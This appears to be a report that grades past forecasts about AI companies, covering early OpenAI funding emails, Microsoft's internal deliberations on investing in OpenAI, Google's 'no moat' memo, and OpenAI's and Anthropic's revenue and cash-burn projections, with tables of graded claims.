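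Musk was wrong that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year "immediately". Four years later it was spending about half a billion a year. It hadn't raised billions a year either. Microsoft's funding up to the end of 2022 averaged roughly $750 million a year. On that budget OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that was well ahead of its competitors in 2020, and then ChatGPT. If its leaders had followed Musk's advice to "forget it", they would have given up four years before ChatGPT. Several hundred million dollars may have been enough to make OpenAI relevant, if GPT-3 was enough to do so. The non-profit had spent only $91 million in its first three years, and OpenAI's spending in 2019 and 2020 is unpublished but unlikely to have been higher than in later years.

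None of the founders foresaw in these emails how OpenAI would catch up. In his December 2018 update, Altman wrote first about Dota, then the robot hand, and only then language. He hoped the language work would produce short stories and a good dialogue bot the next year.

### Two scores for 0%

Without its condition, Musk's 0% forecast was wrong, because by January 2023 Microsoft was paying $10 billion for an advantage over Google that it expected OpenAI's systems to provide. Read this way, the forecast gets the worst possible scores, a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. OpenAI stands to benefit from this reading, and its March 2024 post summarised an earlier remark of Musk's as "our probability of success was 0", with no condition.

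The forecast applied only if OpenAI's execution and resources did not change dramatically. Within three months OpenAI had opened a for-profit arm, and within a year it had $1 billion from Microsoft, about nineteen times everything it had spent in 2018. That is a dramatic change in the ordinary sense of the word, so the forecast cannot be scored.

This tally uses the conditional version of Musk's forecast because that is the one he wrote. A critic could object that later in the same email he defined the "dramatic" change as billions a year immediately. OpenAI became relevant without that change, so under this definition his forecast scores as badly as before. The objection has some force, but his demand for immediate billions is already graded separately, and using it to define "dramatic" would count one mistake twice.

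Musk ranked the contenders badly, which neither score reflects. In February 2018 he gave Tesla a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, and in December he gave OpenAI no chance. OpenAI became the counterweight, and when Musk wanted his own in 2023, he started a new company instead of using Tesla. He had followed his 2016 rule of overestimating the competitor, but it didn't help him judge which challenger to back.

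| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Nobody can stop the development of AI | None | Leading developers never held back | Cannot be scored |
| Nov 2015 | Musk | OpenAI has $1 billion in funding; he will cover any gap | None | $133 million in donations | Wrong |
| Feb 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's chance of "a deep mind" passes 10% | 2018–19 | Event undefined | Cannot be scored |
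| July 2017 | Sutskever | Hardware speeds up tenfold a year | 2021–22 | About eightfold in five years | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Unsolved in 2026 | Wrong |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | AI proves a long-standing theorem | July 2020 | Happened years late | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | About 2025 | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
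| July 2017 | Sutskever | Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | November 2022 | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | AGI possible with under $10 billion of hardware | None | OpenAI has spent more, without an agreed AGI | Cannot be scored |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | 5,000 GPUs for at most $12 million | July 2018 | Purchases not public | Cannot be scored |
| Sept 2017 | Altman | Donors will give tens of millions | None | $86 million, 2018–21 | Borne out |
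| Sept 2017 | Brockman, Sutskever | A determined effort would raise hundreds of millions from donors | None | OpenAI turned to investors | Cannot be scored |
| Jan 2018 | Musk | Certain failure without dramatic action | None | Dramatic action followed | Cannot be scored |
| Jan 2018 | Karpathy | Only Tesla could reach Google-scale capital | Jan 2028 | OpenAI did so without Tesla | Wrong |
| Jan 2018 | Brockman, Karpathy | Investors will put large sums into OpenAI | None | $1 billion in 2019, $10 billion in 2023 | Borne out |
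| Jan 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI broadly solves safety | Jan 2021 | Unsolved in 2026 | Wrong |
| Dec 2018 | Altman | Enough money for about two years | Dec 2020 | New funding arrived first | Cannot be scored |
| Dec 2018 | Musk | OpenAI needs billions a year immediately | 2019 | $0.5 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2024 | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Dec 2018 | Musk | 0% chance of relevance without dramatic change | None | Dramatic change followed | Cannot be scored (wrong if the condition is ignored) |

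## Internal messages about rivals at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, 2017 to 2023

Less than two years before Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, its executives decided that OpenAI was not worth a large discount on computing. Their emails became evidence in Musk's lawsuit and in the US government's antitrust case against Google. People writing to colleagues about how to spend their company's money have less reason to exaggerate than founders seeking a donation, but an executive who wants a larger budget still gains by making a rival look formidable.

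### Microsoft and the Dota project

In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs, so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best Dota 2 players. Afterwards he thought there was a good chance Microsoft would agree, GeekWire reported from the court files. In August Altman told Nadella that the work would lead to "major new breakthroughs". He estimated that it would need about $300 million of computing at the list prices of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

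Jason Zander, who ran Azure, called the cost a non-starter. He wrote in an email that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently elsewhere (quoted in Warren, *Microsoft was worried OpenAI would run off to Amazon and ‘shit-talk’ Azure*). Microsoft refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

Nobody can check Altman's $300 million figure, because OpenAI never published what the project cost. OpenAI had been paying Microsoft a sixth of list price, and at that rate $300 million of computing would have cost it $50 million, about as much as the non-profit spent in total in 2018. Altman's phrase "major new breakthroughs" is too vague to grade, although OpenAI's system beat the world champions in April 2019.

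By January 2018 Altman was instead proposing that OpenAI work with Microsoft's Xbox division and share OpenAI's technology and intellectual property if Microsoft sponsored more of the Dota research. Xbox was interested but could not pay for the research on its own. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to PC Gamer, and that he did not know what Microsoft would get for its money. He complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research at Microsoft, had also seen no immediate breakthrough when he visited OpenAI a year earlier.

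Nadella was less sure. He couldn't tell what OpenAI was researching, but he thought it was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or other customers. He had also heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. If Musk was saying this, he was contradicting what he had told OpenAI's leaders that January, when he predicted certain failure.

Scott and Shum were right that AGI was not imminent, but that was a poor reason to refuse OpenAI's offer, because Microsoft could profit from something far short of AGI. Five months later OpenAI published the first of the GPT language models that led to ChatGPT. Altman's second offer had included the access to technology that Scott said was missing, and Microsoft later paid $1 billion for a deal that included a licence. The price of the 2018 offer is not public, so it is unclear whether it was a bargain.

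The executives worried more about Amazon than about OpenAI's research. Scott feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitors. Both men described a risk without giving a probability, so their warnings cannot be scored. OpenAI had already gone to Google, and Amazon became a major partner only much later. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon. That April, OpenAI told its staff that the Microsoft deal had limited its ability to reach business customers, many of whom used Amazon's service.

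### Google's lead and the first $1 billion

Scott changed his mind within eighteen months. On 12 June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been highly dismissive of AI laboratories while they competed over games, which he called "a mistake". He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. His main example in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) was BERT, a language model whose design Google had published. Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large version because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. One measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions had just risen by 10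 percentage points.

Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, but his BERT example supports a lag of about one year. In February 2020, eight months after the email, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, the largest language model published up to then. It had 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That was 50 times as many as the version of BERT that had taken Microsoft six months. Parameters are only one measure of scale, and Scott's warning probably helped speed up the work. Microsoft was behind, but if Scott meant that it would need years to catch up, he overestimated the gap.

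He and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked the board that month for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI. Scott wrote that gaps in experience and talent would make it "time-consuming and risky" for Microsoft to build its own programme, GeekWire reported from the trial. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build, as Google's researchers did for Google. Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft "to just do our own".

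The board approved the deal, which the companies announced in July 2019. Microsoft received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an effective veto over major decisions. Within six months the companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Nadella gave two explanations for the investment. In 2019 he forwarded Scott's email about Google to Hood and told her it explained "why I want us to do this". In his later deposition, he said he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. The first explanation deserves more weight because he wrote it at the time, before anyone had sued. However, most of Scott's email is redacted, and it became public through the case against Google, where the passages about Google were the relevant ones. The redacted passages may include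 what Scott wrote about OpenAI.

Scott's fear of Google is also hard to separate from his belief in language models, since Google's progress convinced him that they worked. A rival's results can be good evidence about a technology even when the estimate of the rival's lead is poor. Microsoft's decision to invest was therefore better than Scott's forecast, because investing made sense whether the company was one year behind or five.

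Hood thought OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was so high that it was barely a constraint. She wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment. The companies removed the cap in 2025, so nobody can make that comparison.

### IBM and the $92 billion projection

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Nadella was preparing to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI when he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built a successful personal computer in the early 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, which ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it diverted scarce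 computing from its own AI teams.

He was describing an outcome he wanted to avoid, not predicting it, but part of it happened. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue depended on OpenAI in August 2026, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total. At that rate, Microsoft earns Zander's $500 million from OpenAI in less than five days. But Microsoft is still far larger than OpenAI and, unlike IBM, owns a large part of the partner it feared. The dependency does not settle the argument with Gates, because Microsoft's own teams might have done more with the computing that went to OpenAI.

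Fear of dependence could have been a reason for Microsoft not to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft's leaders also set the company a commercial test. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman told staff they had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure the next investment. OpenAI's 2022 revenue fell far short of that, but Microsoft still invested $10 billion in January 2023. By then, it had stronger evidence of demand from ChatGPT. Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had 6 million daily users, as many as it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

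That month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. According to a footnote, the return would rise by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. The $92 billion was probably the most Microsoft could receive if OpenAI did very well, because OpenAI still capped its investors' returns and a fixed annual increase looks more like a contract term than a business forecast. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

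OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). At that price, the roughly 27% stake Microsoft received in the 2025 restructuring would be worth about $338 billion, or 3.7 times the projection. The stake may have shrunk since, because OpenAI issued new shares when it raised $122 billion in March 2026. If Microsoft bought none of them, it would hold about 23%, worth around $290 billion.

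Smith's projection cannot be scored, and neither figure properly measures its error. He projected a capped return, but Microsoft now has uncapped shares that it has not sold. The $13 billion also leaves out most of what Microsoft spent. Michael Wetter, its head of corporate development, testified that investment commitments, infrastructure and hosting for OpenAI came to more than $100 billion by June 2026. On paper, Microsoft has still clearly done better than its board was told to hope for.

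Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not require an accurate forecast. If it could return only $92 billion or nothing, a $13 billion investment would break even with a 14% chance of success, ignoring the delay before any return. A director who gave OpenAI a 30% chance and one who gave it 80% should both have voted yes, although if OpenAI succeeded, their Brier scores would be 0.49 and 0.04 respectively (lower is better). Microsoft's good result is weak evidence that frightened executives usually invest well, because these emails became public only after OpenAI succeeded and Musk sued. Similar bets on companies that failed seldom leave such a detailed record.

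### OpenAI's plan to discourage competitors

OpenAI was worried about smaller rivals by then. On 1 October 2022 Altman told its board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI, a London start-up, had just released a free image generator. Altman wrote that releases like the one he proposed helped to discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and made it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

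Altman was right that someone else was about to release such a model. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers a family of models called LLaMA, and within about a week someone leaked them to the public. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. By mid-March a programmer had LLaMA running on a MacBook.

His claim about discouraging competitors cannot be scored because it depended on a release that OpenAI did not make. OpenAI published no open language model until August 2025, and that one was far more capable than GPT-3. LLaMA provides a rough test of his reasoning. Stanford researchers adapted it within days, and several other groups released their own versions within weeks. Two of LLaMA's developers helped to found the French company Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023 to build open models. The free model gave newcomers something to build on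 and made investors more willing to fund them. An earlier release by OpenAI might have had a different effect, but this evidence suggests that it would have encouraged competitors.

The quoted passage does not discuss what the model would do for users. Altman was applying the race argument on a small scale. His forecast about the rival was good, but he was probably wrong about how a release would affect rivals.

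### A Google engineer on open models

The burst of work on LLaMA alarmed Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Fortune (2023) reported that in early April 2023 he circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) made the memo public on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, stressing that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. In July, Hassabis told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but rejected its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail.

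Sernau thought volunteers were overtaking the big companies because they could adapt existing models so cheaply. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added parameters and leaves a model's original ones unchanged, so someone could customise a model in an evening for about $100. Each improvement could build on earlier ones, whereas a company that trained a giant model from scratch discarded those improvements. He concluded that small models would win in the long run because people could improve them faster, and that Google "should not expect to be able to catch up".

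Sernau was wrong on both points. As of December 2026, the best open models still trail those of Google and OpenAI by some months. The leading open developers also stopped keeping their models small. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as the 540-billion-parameter Google model he used as his example of excess.

He was wrong partly because he trusted weak tests. He cited a comparison in which people preferred an open model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Researchers at Berkeley, including some of Koala's developers, reported in May 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its accuracy. Cheaply adapting an existing model worked and is still widely done, but it could not replace the expensive training of the underlying model.

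Sernau also wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were "comparable in quality". Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 77% in a year. In 2023 Sernau used "comparable" for models that he admitted were slightly worse than Google's. The best open models of 2026 meet that standard, so his claim is wrong. Someone who takes "comparable" to mean equal would say that free models have never met his condition.

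He was much more accurate about secrecy. He argued that companies could not keep a technical advantage for long when researchers kept changing jobs and outsiders could afford to experiment. In July 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta released an open model roughly equal to it. He also called Meta the "one clear winner" because everyone was building on its design, but the best open models now come from China.

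Google kept its best models closed and continued to train large ones. In February 2024 it also released Gemma, a family of small open models, much as Sernau had recommended, though there is no public evidence that his memo was the reason. Google's managers were right to ignore his forecast about large models. Following his advice about small ones carried little risk, because it made sense even if open models did not win.

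Sernau was not an executive, so his claims say little about how well leaders forecast.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2017 | Altman | Dota work will bring major breakthroughs | None | "Major" undefined | Cannot be scored |
| Aug 2017 | Altman | Dota needs about $300 million of computing at list prices | None | Cost not public | Cannot be scored |
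| Jan 2018 | Scott | No imminent AGI breakthrough | None | None followed | Borne out |
| June 2019 | Scott | Microsoft is multiple years behind in scale | None | Largest published language model in eight months | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| June 2019 | Scott | Building alone would be slow and risky | None | Microsoft backed OpenAI | Cannot be scored |
| July 2019 | Hood | Azure revenue will far exceed the capped return if OpenAI succeeds | None | Cap removed in 2025 | Cannot be scored |
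| Oct 2022 | Altman | Someone else will soon release a GPT-3-class model that runs locally | "Soon" | LLaMA leaked in March 2023 | Borne out |
| Oct 2022 | Altman | Releasing one would discourage rivals and their funders | None | OpenAI did not release it | Cannot be scored |
| Jan 2023 | Smith | $92 billion return for Microsoft | None | Stake worth about $290–338 billion, on changed terms | Cannot be scored |
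| Apr 2023 | Sernau (engineer) | Google cannot catch up with open models | None | Google is ahead of them | Wrong |
| Apr 2023 | Sernau (engineer) | Small models win in the long run | None | The best open models are very large | Wrong |
| Apr 2023 | Sernau (engineer) | People will not pay if free models are comparable | None | OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion | Wrong |
| Apr 2023 | Sernau (engineer) | Companies cannot keep a technical edge secret for long | None | Open model matched GPT-4 in sixteen months | Borne out |
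| Apr 2023 | Sernau (engineer) | Meta is the clear winner from open models | None | The best open models are Chinese | Wrong |

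## Revenue and cash projections given to investors

Microsoft's $92 billion projection had no date, but companies raising money from investors usually have to say how much they expect to earn and spend each year. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their projections repeatedly since early 2025, and each version can be compared with what happened.

Nearly all the projections come from press reports of leaked documents, most often in The Information. Anthropic's results are better sourced. They appear in its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it. An amendment in November added figures up to the end of September. OpenAI is still private. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter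 capefearadvisors. OpenAI's figures for 2026 come from unnamed sources and leaked presentations.

Leaked figures can be quite inaccurate. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a draft of Anthropic's filing listed operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025. The earlier leaks that Epoch AI used put them at $9.7 billion. Those leaks may have left out costs such as shares given to staff, and OpenAI's leaked figures could have similar gaps.

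Cash burn and operating loss can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic burned $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Nair and Dey in *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that by December 2025 the company was on pace to burn $2.8 billion that year. But its operating loss, which includes some non-cash costs, rose from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion, so operating loss can't be used to test a forecast of cash burn.

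### OpenAI's cash burn

The first three columns of forecasts below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which reproduces figures from The Information. The last column comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). All figures are in billions of dollars, and a minus sign means OpenAI expected to burn cash.

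| Year | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) | – |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | – |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | – |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | – |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $11 billion in cash in 2028. By autumn it expected to burn $47 billion that year. *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports*, a Reuters report by Jaiswal, gives the autumn figure as $45 billion. Early in 2026 OpenAI expected $85 billion, 7.7 times its forecast of about a year before. If it does burn $85 billion in 2028, its first forecast will have been too low by that factor. OpenAI also changed its forecast of the worst year, which it had originally expected to be 2027, with burn roughly halving in 2028.

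OpenAI's forecast of how much more cash it would take in than spend in 2030 hardly changed, going from $41 billion to $38 billion to $39 billion. Over the same three forecasts, the total cash it expected to burn from 2025 to 2029 rose from $34 billion to $226 billion. Reaching the 2030 figure originally required cash flow to improve by $29 billion in a single year, but by early 2026 it required an improvement of $90 billion. The 2030 figure looks like a target that OpenAI adjusted its other numbers to reach. OpenAI also raised its revenue forecasts, which could in principle have offset the higher costs, but it would be a coincidence for the two to cancel out almost exactly twice.

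OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn continued to rise. In a July 2026 presentation, it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Its early 2026 forecasts for the same years add up to $179 billion after subtracting the surplus expected in 2030.

In early 2025, OpenAI forecast its cash burn for that year well, with a size error of 1.1 against a result of about $8 billion. Its forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. Measured against the December estimate of $45 billion, the size error was 5.6 for the forecast made in early 2025, 2.6 for the one made in autumn 2025 and 1.8 for the one made in February 2026. The forecasts improved over time, but even the last, made after the year had begun, was far too low.

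For a few months the February forecast had looked too high. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. At that pace it would have burned less than $15 billion in the year. It now expects to burn about $41 billion in the other nine months.

In December OpenAI also lowered its forecast for 2027 cash burn from $57 billion to $40 billion. Its expected burn for 2026 and 2027 together is now $85 billion, slightly more than the $82 billion it forecast in February. OpenAI may simply have spent some of the money earlier than planned, but the new forecast also depends on 2027 revenue of about $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*), compared with about $62 billion in the February version. If revenue matched the older forecast, OpenAI could burn up to $43 billion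 more than it now expects, though doing less work for customers would save some money.

### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's first revenue projections after ChatGPT's release were much too low. In December 2022, Reuters reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts actual revenue at about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, or about five times and four times the projections. At the time, the company had only a few weeks of evidence about how popular ChatGPT would be.

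OpenAI's forecasts were far better by 2025. Early that year it expected about $12.7 billion in revenue, and it booked $13.07 billion. The Information commented in mid-2025 that the projections of OpenAI and Anthropic might have sounded crazy six months earlier. OpenAI's accuracy was partly luck, because its errors offset each other. By autumn, it expected ChatGPT to bring in about $2 billion more than it had projected at the start of the year, but it had raised its total forecast by only $300 million, so it must have cut its forecasts for everything else by about $1.7 billion.

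OpenAI forecast 2026 revenue of $30 billion in autumn 2025 and again in February 2026. It raised the forecast to $36 billion in July, then told investors late in the year to expect $35 billion. Based on that last estimate, the $30 billion forecast was too low by a factor of 1.17, a size error small enough for the forecast to count as borne out.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI had expected substantial growth over those two months. According to Huxiu, it reportedly expected in October to end the year at an annualised $70 billion or more, which would now require 40% growth in December. OpenAI is therefore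 on course to miss its October forecast, even though it is on course to beat the revenue forecast it made a year ago.

Annualised figures also depend on how a company calculates them. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. If so, part of the figure is a forecast. OpenAI booked about $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year, but its annualised figure at the end of that quarter was $50 billion. Both figures can be right if sales grew quickly during the quarter, but only the booked revenue has come in. To book $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would need its annualised revenue to average more than twice its current level.

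### Was the extra burn a choice?

OpenAI's leaders have presented its losses as a choice. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said in November 2025 that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. Altman argued that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. On this view, OpenAI invested more because demand grew faster than expected, so its higher cash burn doesn't show that it forecast badly.

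OpenAI raised its forecasts of near-term burn much more than its forecasts of revenue. Between autumn 2025 and early 2026, its revenue forecast stayed at $30 billion for 2026 and rose from $60 billion to about $62 billion for 2027, while its combined burn forecast for those two years rose from $52 billion to $82 billion. During 2026, it added $20 billion to its expected burn for the year but only about $5 billion to its expected revenue. It kept increasing its spending in the second half of the year, when growth stalled.

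OpenAI chose some of the extra spending, since customer demand does not force a company to train more expensive models. It raised its 2026 training budget from $19 billion in the autumn 2025 forecast to $32 billion in early 2026, an increase larger than the whole rise in expected cash burn for that year. OpenAI is also paying to develop its own chip and consumer devices. It could afford all this, because it had $130 billion on its balance sheet in December 2026, according to a source who spoke to Fortune.

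Serving users took a larger share of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 than the company had planned. It aimed for a gross margin of 46% but managed 33%, down from 40% the year before, according to The Decoder. Demand had exceeded expectations, and OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. This is the best evidence that unexpected growth raised its cash burn, but the effect was small. Missing the margin target cost about $1.7 billion on that year's revenue, while OpenAI's burn forecasts for later years rose by tens of billions. The missed target is also hard to reconcile with Friar's claim about healthy margins.

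OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2030 from about $200 billion in autumn 2025 to $350 billion in July 2026. The company was mostly spending in anticipation of growth it hoped for several years later. That choice may yet prove a good one, but the early 2025 projection of 2026 cash burn was still a forecasting error, because it had to account for OpenAI's own future decisions. An investor who relied on it was wrong by a factor of more than five. If competition pushes a company to spend more than it planned, the company may be unable to predict its own budget without first predicting what its rivals will do.

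### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue forecasts were far too low, even though a company raising money has a reason to exaggerate them. The table gives booked revenue in billions of dollars. The forecasts come from leaks and the results from Anthropic's filings.

| Year | Feb 2025, base case | Feb 2025, optimistic | Summer 2025, optimistic | Early 2026, upper figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
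| 2025 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | – | 4.6 |
| 2026 | – | – | 15.2 | 18 | 33.2 by the end of September |
| 2027 | 12 | 34.5 | 38.9 | 55 | – |
| 2028 | – | – | 70 | – | – |

The February figures come from Nair and Dey and from The Information, and the summer 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than twice its base case and about a quarter above its optimistic one. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it booked $17 billion, well above its original base case for all of 2027. The size errors for 2026 are already 2.2 for the summer 2025 forecast and 1.8 for the early 2026 one. If Anthropic books the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the errors will rise to 3.3 and 2.8.

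The Information described the summer 2025 projections as Anthropic's most optimistic forecasts. Kahn reported that Anthropic gave investors a higher figure for 2026 that August, of as much as $26 billion. This was probably annualised revenue, since Live in the Future's *Anthropic Is Projecting $200 Billion in 2028 Revenue* (2026) cites a Reuters report of $20 billion to $26 billion on that measure. The higher figure was also too low, as Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $80 billion by the end of October 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

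Amodei's forecast in an interview was more accurate than his company's projections for investors. In December 2025 he said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, and the two companies' projections for 2026 still put Anthropic behind, with at most $15.2 billion against OpenAI's $30 billion. Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, when it booked $11.6 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which implies a little under $7 billion in the second. Amodei's "maybe" makes this a weak prediction, but it is graded here as a claim that the event was likely, which makes it correct.

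### Anthropic's cash and its public offering

Anthropic also expected to burn cash for longer than it did. In February 2025 its managers forecast that it would stop in 2027. The Information reported that early in 2026 they raised their revenue forecasts but delayed the date to 2028, because they expected the cost of training and running models to grow even faster. Leaked documents described by Smith projected that Anthropic would burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operations instead produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. They produced $6.6 billion over the first nine months.

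The February 2025 forecast counts as correct because Anthropic stopped burning cash before the deadline. The early 2026 revision was wrong because it came just before the company's cash flow turned positive. Both grades use cash from operations, which excludes spending on equipment. If the forecasts included that spending, the improvement might be smaller.

Anthropic is not yet reliably profitable. It made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $567 million in the third quarter. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in that quarter. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came mainly from the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes gained value as investors valued Anthropic more highly, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss for the company even though it pays out no cash.

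Anthropic's costs were harder to predict than its cash flow might suggest. It expected a gross margin of 50% in 2025, but a later leak put the figure at 40%. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity at higher prices, and gave this as the main reason its profit margin fell. It had underestimated demand, as OpenAI had in 2025. That is a more comfortable error than overestimating demand, but it forces a company to rent computers when they are scarce. Amodei had mocked competitors in 2025 for risking too much debt on data centres, but by November 2026 Anthropic itself had computing commitments worth about $895 billion.

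Anthropic's forecasts for the next few months were much more accurate. Around the start of June 2026 it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and it booked $11.6 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) noted that the company also warned that data centre spending could push later quarters back into loss. This report does not grade that warning because of its wording, but Anthropic did make a loss in the third quarter, as it had warned it might.

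Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 forced it to publish results that outsiders could compare with its old projections, but they can't yet test the newer ones. In August Reuters reported that the company's bankers were telling investors to expect revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. A year earlier, Anthropic's own forecast for 2028 had been $70 billion. Bankers selling shares have a reason to be optimistic, though Anthropic's record so far gives no reason to expect an overestimate. The share price is little help in judging the new forecast, because reports in the first week of December put it anywhere from slightly below the offer price to 45% above it.

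The table leaves out forecasts made in the second half of the period they cover, because companies can easily predict a year's results when most of the year is over. Results for 2026 are the latest figures or estimates.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | OpenAI | Revenue of $200 million | 2023 | About $1 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
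| Dec 2022 | OpenAI | Revenue of $1 billion | 2024 | About $4 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Revenue of about $12.7 billion | 2025 | $13.07 billion | Borne out |
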